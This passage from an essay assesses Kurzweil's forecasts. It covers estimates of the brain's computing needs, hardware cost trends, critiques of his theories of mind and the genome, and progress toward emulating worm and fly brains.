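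Some of his reasoning is weak. He argues that Kurzweil relied on less than 1 per cent of present knowledge, because knowledge in neuroscience had doubled about every year since 2005, but knowing more about neurons does not necessarily mean that they compute more. He also gives the average firing rate as 200 spikes a second, which is over a hundred times what Lennie's energy calculation allows. His point about dendrites is more serious, and a later experiment tested it.

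In a 2021 study, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex and recorded how it responded. They then trained artificial neural networks on these recordings to find out how large a network had to be to predict the model's behaviour millisecond by millisecond. In an earlier version of the work, described by Carlsmith, the successful network had seven layers with 128 channels each. It predicted the model's spikes very accurately and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in its voltage.

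The team traced most of the difficulty to the NMDA receptor. It lets current into the cell only when the membrane around it is already active, so signals that arrive close together reinforce each other. When the researchers removed its effect from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated that the larger network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about twice Dettmers's total.

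This is the best evidence for a very high figure, but predicting something can take far more computation than it usefully performs. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. The brain may not depend on the exact voltage of each neuron or the exact millisecond of each spike. To answer this objection, Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing whether a single living neuron can be taught a task that such a network can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits.

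They also expected that someone might find a smaller network, and in 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues did. Their artificial neuron, which has slowly fading internal memories, matched the same cell model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had millions. If a computer uses each number about once a millisecond, this comes to roughly 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10¹⁸ for the brain. So most of the original 10²¹ came from the kind of network the earlier researchers had chosen. Simulating a human brain may take somewhat more, since Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, including Beniaguev, reported in 2024 that human neurons are more complex than those of rats.

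The structure of dendrites gives another reason to expect that they add only modestly to the total. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that dendrites form a tree, which limits how their signals can combine. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a threshold that takes ten operations, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own threshold, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with a threshold for every input, the total would be only about eleven times as high. But this assumes that the computer adds up every input each time. In Carlsmith's count, it does work only when a spike arrives, and most inputs are idle at any moment. Compared with that, recalculating every branch each millisecond could take 100 or 1,000 times as much computation.

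A figure between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ therefore seems most likely for a program that works roughly as the brain does. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ could be a hundred times too low, but there is little reason to think it is a hundred thousand times too low.

### What an error would cost in years

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the delay would be about eight years if his estimate were a thousand times too low, fifteen years if it were a million times too low, and twenty-one years if a billion times.

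Each of these delays is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a factor of a million is about twenty. In Kurzweil's figures, the first ten doublings take eight years, the next ten take seven, and the ten after that take six. These figures depend on growth that keeps getting faster, which has not happened.

The table compares his delays with those at three steady rates. The sixteen-month rate comes from the 2024 book, where Kurzweil also reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. The other two are Epoch AI's estimate for recent AI chips and the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 32-bit arithmetic.

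| If the estimate is too low by a factor of | Kurzweil in 2005 | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 13 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000 | 15 years | 27 years | 34 years | 50 years |
| 1,000,000,000 | 21 years | 40 years | 51 years | 75 years |

At the measured rates, the delays are two to three times as long as Kurzweil claimed, or longer. Even at his own current rate, a millionfold error would cause nearly twice the delay he claimed.

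The larger errors are unlikely, because if Kurzweil's estimate were a million times too low, the brain would perform 10²² operations a second, which is above the Landauer ceiling. A thousandfold error is more plausible, and would delay a $1,000 machine with the brain's computing power from about 2035 to the early 2050s, if prices keep falling at Epoch AI's rate.

The delay to the Singularity itself might never end. Kurzweil's 2045 calculation requires $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps, which is already far above the ceiling that *GATE* estimated. If matching a brain takes a thousand times more computation, the requirement rises to 10²⁹ cps. More years of growth would not help unless a new kind of computer raised the ceiling. The problem matters much less for a single human-level machine, because a company can spend more than $1,000 on it.

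### A current AI cluster

xAI's Colossus had about 200,000 chips in March 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which gives a combined peak of about 2 × 10²⁰. That is 20,000 times Kurzweil's 2005 figure for one brain and twenty times his figure for copying a person. It falls short only of the most extreme estimates, at a fifth of Dettmers's total and a tenth of the figure derived from the seven-layer network.

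If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, one Nvidia H100 performs arithmetic fast enough to match a human brain. A lack of raw speed is then unlikely to prevent a large company from running a human-level program. But one chip might still be unable to hold such a program or run it at full speed.

Memory is the more obvious obstacle. Storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ connections at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Kurzweil's own estimates of human memory differ by a factor of 100,000. In one, he supposed that an expert masters about 100,000 chunks of knowledge, that these are perhaps 1 per cent of everything the person knows, and that each chunk takes a million bits. That makes 10¹³ bits, which would fit on 16 chips. In the other, he counted connections and allowed 10,000 bits for each. That makes 10¹⁸ bits, which would fill about 1.6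 million chips, eight times as many as Colossus had.

A computer must also move data to where it does the arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. Today's AI programs cope with this by using each number many times after fetching it. A program that imitates spiking neurons might fetch a synapse's strength, add it once and move on to a synapse stored somewhere else, so it would run at well under 1 per cent of the chip's peak speed. Carlsmith leaves such problems out of his estimate by assuming enough memory and fast enough connections, though he notes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, had to regenerate the synapses in a large brain simulation at every step because storing them would have taken 10,000 terabytes.

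Learning has to be counted separately, because training a program takes far more computation than running it. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture, but training it took a billion times as many. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first twenty years, which Colossus could match in under an hour at peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train GPT-4, over thirty times the brain's total, yet GPT-4 could not do everything a twenty-year-old can. Either the estimate for the brain is too low, or the brain learns more from each operation, perhaps because it starts with abilities that evolved.

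Building more hardware cannot show us which of these is true or how to write the program. When Japan's K computer reached Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for the brain, nobody knew how to write a human-level program for it.

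## Can science work out how the brain thinks in time?

Kurzweil expected the study of the brain to yield effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, but it has not. Researchers have far more data than they had in 2005, and they can predict how parts of a mouse's visual system will respond to a new film. But nobody can yet explain how a human brain understands a sentence or makes a plan. Kurzweil's argument that the brain's basic design may be fairly compact was better supported.

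### Kurzweil's case

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil distinguishes two ways of building an intelligent machine. In the analytic approach, engineers devise a method from the problem. A chess program, for example, searches a huge tree of moves and countermoves, although human players mostly recognise patterns. In the neuromorphic approach, engineers find out how the brain does something and write a program that does it the same way. Kurzweil uses "neuromorphic" here for software, though the word now usually refers to hardware. He thought AI researchers had relied on analytic methods because they lacked the tools to see how the brain works.

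Kurzweil expected better scanners to change this. By his account, the resolution by volume of noninvasive scanners was doubling about every year. In 2005, functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, could pick out regions one to three millimetres across. He compared such scans to placing magnetic sensors around an unfamiliar computer to see which circuit board was busy, which would not show how the board worked.

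Twenty yearly doublings would have improved the resolution a millionfold by volume, or a hundredfold in each direction. A scanner in 2025 could then have shown details a hundredth of a millimetre across, about the size of a neuron's cell body. Progress has been much slower. One of the sharpest scanners for human brains, which David Feinberg and colleagues at Berkeley described in 2023, resolves about 0.4 millimetres.

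Kurzweil expected the finest detail to come from nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the brain's capillaries in the 2020s and record from billions of places. The neuroscientist David Linden (2011), in *The Singularity is Far*, compared a nanobot in brain tissue to a Volkswagen trying to get through a car park full of SUVs half an inch apart. The nanobot would also need a power source and a way to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies. The comparison applies only to nanobots that leave the blood vessels. Kurzweil had also considered ones that would stay inside and reach out with a very thin arm, but nobody has built either kind.

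Kurzweil also argued that an organ can be simpler to model than its cells. A single insulin-producing cell in the pancreas is very complicated, but a model of how the whole pancreas regulates insulin can ignore most of that detail. He expected the same of brain regions and cited Watts's sound-locating software as an early success.

The pancreas example has held up well. In 2016, US regulators approved a device that measures glucose and adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin automatically. But its designers knew what the pancreas was supposed to do and could measure whether their device did it. Watts had the same advantage with sound. Nobody can yet write down the function that a simulation should reproduce for the brain regions involved in planning or abstract thought.

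Researchers can imitate part of a neural circuit without being able to fully explain how the circuit works. The lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, which controls muscles in the stomach, has about thirty neurons. Kurzweil describes an experiment in which researchers in San Diego connected electronic neurons to living ones from this circuit, and the mixed network behaved like an all-living one. Yet researchers who have the complete wiring map still cannot fully explain how even small portions of the circuit work, according to Matthew Cobb's *The Idea of the Brain*, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*.

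### A theory of pattern recognisers

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil proposed that the neocortex contains a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers, each made up of roughly a hundred neurons. In his account, when someone reads, the lowest recognisers detect strokes, the next level combines strokes into letters, and a higher level combines letters into words. Signals also travel downwards. If a smudge hides one letter of a familiar word, the word-level recogniser makes the missing letter's recogniser more likely to respond. Kurzweil thinks the same process underlies nearly all thought, including memory and abstract ideas.

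To build such a system, Kurzweil proposed hierarchical hidden Markov models, which his companies had used for speech recognition. A hidden Markov model assumes that an unobserved sequence, such as the words a speaker intends, produces the signal a machine receives. The program calculates the most likely sequence from the probability that each item follows another and the probability that it produces a given sound. Kurzweil would set the system's parameters with genetic algorithms, which try many variations and keep the best. He was less impressed by artificial neural networks, the method that soon afterwards produced most of AI's progress.

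Neuroscientists criticised the theory. Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, reviewed the book for *Science* in 2013. In the passages Vice quotes, he says Kurzweil mistakes the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, for cortex, and confuses some of the fibres that bring signals into a neuron with those that carry them out. Koch added that neuroscientists did not yet understand even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and he called Kurzweil's claim that hidden Markov models would soon explain a human brain "complete bosh".

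The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more damaging objection in his *New Yorker* review, *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind* (2012). He wrote that Kurzweil could have programmed his theory and compared its predictions with human behaviour, but never did. Instead, Kurzweil listed facts about the brain's anatomy and asserted that they fitted his theory. Marcus also thought Kurzweil had reverse-engineered his own companies' software instead of the brain, and the blog post *Early take on Kurzweil's 'How to Create a Mind'* (2012) quotes the passage.

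Anatomical mistakes do not refute the central idea that the neocortex repeats one basic circuit. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed something similar in 1978, and many researchers still take it seriously. But the idea does not specify what the circuit computes, and Kurzweil did not test his answer to that question.

### How much of the design is in the genome?

Kurzweil's best-known argument that the brain is simple starts with DNA. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, which makes about six billion bits in all, or roughly 800 million bytes as Kurzweil rounded it. Much of the sequence repeats, and he estimated that compression would reduce it to between 30 and 100 million bytes. In 2010 he used 50 million and assigned half of that to the brain. He equated those 25 million bytes with about a million lines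 of code.

Myers, the biologist who had objected to Kurzweil's list of milestones, attacked this calculation after reading a press report of a talk. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he argued that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and for controlling when cells make them, not the brain's design. A brain then develops as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Myers considers the genome the data and this process of development the program.

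He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's compressed code. RHEB helps control how cells grow and multiply by activating one group of proteins and inhibiting a pathway that involves another. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring the effect on the others, and they could not have deduced it from the sequence.

Kurzweil replied that the press had misreported him. He had predicted that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, and had never proposed to derive a brain from its genome. He argued that the genome limits how much information the brain's design can contain before the brain interacts with its environment. He added that the brain contains many copies of the same modules. A module with four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum,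 and a more complex one occurs about a billion times in the cortex.

Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that a small starting point does not limit the complexity of what develops from it. For instance, no one can work out how much information is in games and operating systems by counting the transistors in the Intel processor that runs them. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said each neuron's shape and connections are unique and that these differences matter.

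A rough calculation supports both Myers and Kurzweil. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing where each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections leads would take nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is almost 20 million times the 2 × 10⁸ bits that Kurzweil assigns to the brain's share of the genome, so Myers is right that the genome cannot be a wiring plan. Most connections must instead result from general rules, chance and experience, and Kurzweil is right that the inherited rules have to be compact.

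In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella rejected the idea of a brain "prior to its interaction with the environment". The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself properly, and the regions that handle language need exposure to language. Kurzweil partly allows for this. He estimates that a brain's information grows about a billionfold through contact with the world, so even by his figures a finished brain is not compact.

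The remaining possibility in his argument is that the brain learns by a fairly simple procedure. An engineer who found that procedure could let a machine learn the rest, without explaining every circuit in an adult brain. Byrnes defends a view of this kind. It is plausible because a short training program can already produce an artificial neural network with billions of connection strengths. But a short procedure may still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

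Myers's pessimism about biology was also only partly justified. In 2010 he said that scientists had not solved protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods. His prediction was still correct, because knowing a protein's shape is not the same as knowing everything it does in a cell.

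### Does understanding grow exponentially?

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's dates more directly. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their case against human-level AI by 2045 roughly as follows:

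1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.

2. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from inventing something equivalent from scratch.

3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain by 2045. They have barely begun, and brain science does not seem to be accelerating.

4. Duplicating a brain is unlikely too, because a good scan would still leave researchers without enough knowledge of how the parts behave.

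5. Inventing an equivalent is also unlikely, since AI research was far from the goal and did not appear to be improving exponentially.

Kurzweil agrees with the first premise, and the second covers the main options. The third matters most for the route Kurzweil describes in his 2005 book. The fifth has held up least well, because AI has advanced quickly since 2011 without an explanation of the brain.

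Allen and Greaves support it with what they call the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep expanding their theories. Discoveries also come irregularly, and a new one can force researchers to reconsider what they believed. For example, the discovery of neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself, meant that scientists could no longer treat its wiring as fixed. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, thought cancer research and macroeconomics had run into the same problem.

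Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his book. He also used the genome argument against Allen's claim that evolution had individually refined every circuit in the brain. This part of his reply succeeds, because the genome has no room for that many separate designs. On the pace of research, he compared Allen to the critics of the Human Genome Project, who expected it to fail because scientists had sequenced only 1 per cent of the genome halfway through the schedule. If output doubles every year, going from 1 per cent to the whole takes only seven more years.

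Novella explained why the genome was a favourable example. Its last tenth was about as hard to sequence as its first, so faster machines led directly to faster progress. In other fields each gain is harder than the one before. He illustrated this with symbolic figures in which each further 1 per cent takes ten times as much effort as the last. Suppose that research tools double in power every year. They then become ten times as powerful in about 3.3 years, which is just enough for the next 1 per cent. After t years, the number of steps completed is about

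n ≈ t × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3t

so exponential growth in the tools produces only linear growth in understanding.

Linden reported this pattern in his own field, where data about the brain was growing exponentially but insight remained "stubbornly linear". The Allen Brain Atlas, for example, shows where almost every gene is active in a mouse's brain. Neuroscientists found it very useful, but it led to few sudden discoveries. Some of the most important recent ideas in genetics, such as how chemical changes to DNA silence genes, came slowly from small laboratories. A neuroscientist later worried in Nautilus about a future of "big data and small comprehension".

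But none of these writers measured how well scientists understand the brain. AI Impacts concluded that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to judge their claims, because slow progress and a distant goal do not by themselves show that scientists will miss a particular date. It called for comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Myers had similarly complained that Kurzweil never said how much scientists already knew, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning.

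Researchers can at least measure how fast brain data is growing. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. That growth is exponential, as Kurzweil said, but far slower than his yearly doubling. Optical methods have since sped it up, and by 2021 one microscope could record about a million neurons at once in a mouse.

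Understanding is harder to measure, partly because scientists disagree about what would make it complete. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025) put the question to twelve leading neuroscientists, and most suggested that we might never understand it completely. One doubted that anyone would know when we had. Kurzweil's goal is more modest, since he needs only the principles that produce intelligence, but this also makes his prediction harder to test. Novella noted that "basic" principles could mean very little, so someone could claim success at almost any point.

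### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Kurzweil wrote that if engineers could place a sensor at every important point in an unfamiliar computer, they could follow the signals and describe how its circuits work. He suggested that nanobots would give neuroscientists the data to do the same with the brain.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried something very similar in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applying neuroscience's usual methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered the Apple II. Engineers understand the chip completely, so the researchers could check their conclusions against the right answer. They used a wiring map that others had made by photographing the chip through a microscope and identifying its transistors with software. A simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage of every wire while the chip ran three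 video games, which stood in for an animal's behaviour.

First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. A little under half made no difference when disabled, about as many stopped all three games, and a few stopped only one. Each of those few performs a simple operation that the other games happened not to need in the same way, so the fact that disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong doesn't show that it is responsible for playing that game.

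They then looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the picture, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular images. They found some, although those transistors do not process brightness in any useful sense. When they averaged activity over whole areas of the chip, they saw rhythms like those researchers record from brains. Another method, which reduces the activity of thousands of transistors to a few shared patterns, picked out the chip's clock and the signals for reading and writing memory.

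These were real features of the chip, but they did not explain how it works. A one-page textbook diagram can show how the processor fetches an instruction, holds numbers in its registers (small internal stores) and performs arithmetic on them, but the analyses did not recover this.

Some methods do better. In a 2015 study, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, the same two researchers had used an algorithm to sort transistors in part of this chip by location and connections. The resulting groups largely matched real functions, such as inverting a signal or controlling the arithmetic unit. A brain may also be easier to study than a chip, because many neurons often do similar work and losing one seldom matters. And a neuroscientist can design new experiments to test an idea, whereas Jonas and Kording recorded only three games.

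The result still counts against Kurzweil's expectation that enough sensors would lead to an explanation. Engineers who study a competitor's chip succeed because they already know what registers and clocks do, while neuroscientists have no comparable list of the brain's parts and their functions.

### AI models of brain activity

AI has given neuroscientists a new way to use their data. In April 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues described in *Nature* an artificial neural network trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching film clips. Given a small amount of data from a new mouse, it could predict how that animal's neurons would respond, even to moving dots and other patterns unlike the films. It also predicted some of the neurons' anatomical features, including their types.

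This is close to what Kurzweil meant by functional simulation. Researchers can try far more images on the model than they could show a living mouse, then test the most interesting predictions in animals. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues, also in 2025, combined such a model with a wiring map from a mouse whose neurons they had recorded. They found that neurons that respond to similar visual features are more likely to connect, even across different layers or areas of the visual cortex. This is a general rule about how the brain is organised, so the work improved understanding as well as prediction.

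But the rule covers only one sense in one species. Novella had expected the visual cortex to be among the easiest regions to reverse-engineer, because its cells form a grid that corresponds to the field of view. The model that predicts the neurons' activity is also a large network whose inner workings are hard to explain, although researchers can inspect and alter it much more freely than a brain.

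For people, the data are much coarser. A team at Meta won a 2025 competition to predict functional MRI responses to films. Its program combined existing AI models of text, sound and video to predict the average activity of about a thousand brain regions, each containing millions of neurons. Such a program can help researchers find out which regions respond to speech or faces, but it does not explain what the neurons there compute. Kurzweil saw the same limitation in the scans of 2005.

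## Could a brain be copied without being understood?

Researchers could probably copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. They would still have to know how its individual cells and synapses behave, and they don't know this well enough even for a worm. They have complete wiring maps of the nervous systems of the roundworm and the fruit fly, and a program based on the fly's map predicts some of the animal's reflexes well. But nobody has built a model that behaves as one particular animal would. Mapping a single human brain would also cost trillions of dollars at recent prices.

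Copying is the alternative to reverse-engineering in Kurzweil's third premise. If copying worked, human-level AI could be built before neuroscientists explain thought.

### What counts as a copy

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap written at Oxford University, distinguished an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same results as the original. An emulation also produces them in the same way. Suppose x(t) is the state of a brain at time t and I is the input it receives. One rule, f, gives the brain's next state, and another, g, gives its behaviour O:

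x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A program simulates the brain if its outputs match the brain's. To emulate the brain, it must also update its states using the same function f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

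For a whole brain, f consists of a great many local rules about how one neuron or synapse responds to its neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a programmer needs only these rules and a complete list of the parts. Suppose rhythmic firing helps the brain combine the colour and shape of an object. A correct model of the neurons would produce those rhythms even if nobody knew what they were for.

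Copying a brain without understanding it depends on scale separation, which means there is a level of description below which the details can be ignored. A programmer can emulate an old computer by copying what it does with bits, because small variations in its electric currents make no difference. Turbulent water has no such level, since tiny eddies affect large ones. If brains were like this, every simplified model would go wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a suitable level exists somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions, but they don't claim to know where.

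An emulation only has to do what the original brain might have done with slightly different noise. It need not match the original spike for spike. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two identical brains would soon diverge.

### From preserved tissue to a running program

With present methods, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers record as much of the living brain's activity as they can. After death, they preserve the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place.

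2. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and most experts at the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap thought the images would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

3. Software aligns the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. People then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading.

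4. Researchers work out how each part behaves, including how easily a neuron fires, how strong a synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits, and how it changes with learning.

5. A computer calculates the state of every part in small steps of time, while a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

6. Researchers compare the result with recordings they did not use to build it. They also silence or stimulate the same neurons in the model and in living animals, to see whether both respond alike.

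The fourth step is the hardest at present. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells very well but reveal little of the chemistry that determines how they behave. Other methods, such as expansion microscopy, may help. Researchers swell the tissue to many times its size so that an ordinary light microscope can show fine detail along with coloured labels for particular proteins.

### How much detail, and how much computing

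Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to emulate a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The earlier year for each level in the table assumes that computing improves as fast as supercomputer price-performance did, and the later year assumes the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory in terabytes | When $1 million buys the speed |
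|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| Spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| Small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044–2087 |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048–2093 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 |

The figure for the electrical level comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments, updating each 10,000 times a second and allowing 1,000 operations for each update:

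10¹⁵ × 10⁴ × 10³ = 10²² FLOP/s

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's experts expected that copying a brain would require a level of detail somewhere between neurons' spikes and small molecules. The computing power needed varies ten-million-fold across that range. Kurzweil's estimate for copying a person, 10¹⁹ calculations per second, is near the bottom.

At Epoch AI's prices for late 2025, $1 million buys about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a tenth of what the spiking level needs. If prices keep falling at the same rate, it will buy enough in the early 2030s. *GATE* estimates a limit on the computing a dollar can ever buy, which comes to about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second for $1 million. By that estimate, a machine fast enough for the electrical level will always cost more than $1 million. Even Colossus is about fifty times too slow for that level.

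More recent estimates are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating each mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, using models with at most five compartments. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and up to 2,600 terabytes, although human neurons may need more than mouse neurons. Memory is a tighter limit than speed. On these assumptions, a single top-end GPU is fast enough to simulate a whole mouse brain, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the model needs one to two terabytes.

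In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought limited computing power and limited funding for scanning were most likely to hold back brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the lack of data a more fundamental problem. The best example is an animal whose brain would take very little computing power to emulate.

### Why the worm is still unfinished

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome after fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing nerve fibres on printed photographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. An ordinary laptop can run a model of that size, but forty years later no one has emulated the worm.

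One obstacle to copying a brain is missing data. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that a connectome leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it and what electrical properties each neuron has. Researchers can measure these by attaching a fine glass tube to a cell, but in the worm they have done so for only a few kinds of neuron. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, had to borrow many of its values from other species.

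The wiring map can also be a poor guide to how signals travel. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in living worms and recorded how other neurons in the head responded. Across the 23,433 pairs they tested, signals often did not travel as the map suggested. Many of the worm's neurons also communicate by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells with which the releasing neuron has no synapse. The worm makes more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them.

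Combining data from many worms is difficult because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Even the best recordings of neural activity cover only about half of the neurons at once.

The simulations are correspondingly limited. OpenWorm's simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass only from its nervous system to its body. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model published in 2024, adds feedback from the body and zigzags towards food. Its designers adjusted the connections between its 136 neurons until their activity resembled recordings from real worms. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks could forecast a worm's neural activity for about twenty seconds. To reach two minutes, the team would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

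The worm may be harder to emulate than its size suggests. Most of its neurons use gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses. Few people have worked on the problem, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The failure to finish emulating the worm shows that a wiring map is not enough, but it does not show that emulation is impossible.

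### What the fly's wiring can predict

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model with very few assumptions. Every neuron in it follows the same simple rule. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

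wᵢⱼ = W × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. W is a single number for the whole brain, and the only one the researchers adjusted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

They then activated and silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on flies. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and the best evidence so far that wiring can reveal function.

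The tests mostly concerned feeding and antennal grooming, two reflexes that biologists already understood well. The model's neurons stay silent until stimulated, and the model has no gap junctions and almost none of the brain's slower chemical signalling. Flies are also a favourable case. Mineault notes that their brains are wired very similarly from one animal to the next, and that learning shapes the cortex of mammals much more. An emulation of a person would have to capture what that person had learned.

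Another way to fill the gaps is to train the model. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, then adjusted the unknown connection strengths and time constants until it could detect motion in film clips. Many of the simulated cells then responded as the real ones had in earlier experiments. But this works only if researchers know what a circuit is for, and for much of the human brain they don't.

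In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how the system works. Events in the virtual world, such as dust on an antenna, become electrical currents in the matching sensory neurons. The activity spreads through the brain model, and a handful of output neurons control turning, forward speed and feeding. This cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. FlyWire's map does not include the nerve cord, which helps coordinate a fly's legs, so other software had to turn the output neurons' commands into steps.

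The brain model was essentially the one Shiu's team had published in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon released the code for the brain model but not for its link to the body, which was the new part. Eon also said it would emulate a mouse brain within two years, but nothing it has shown so far comes close to that.

A newer connectome from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. In September 2026 it inspired a wave of online videos in which a "fly brain" played Doom or the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the code behind several of them and found that most did not show a fly's brain turning sensations into actions. The Beat Saber program, for example, had learned one song and made little use of its visual input.

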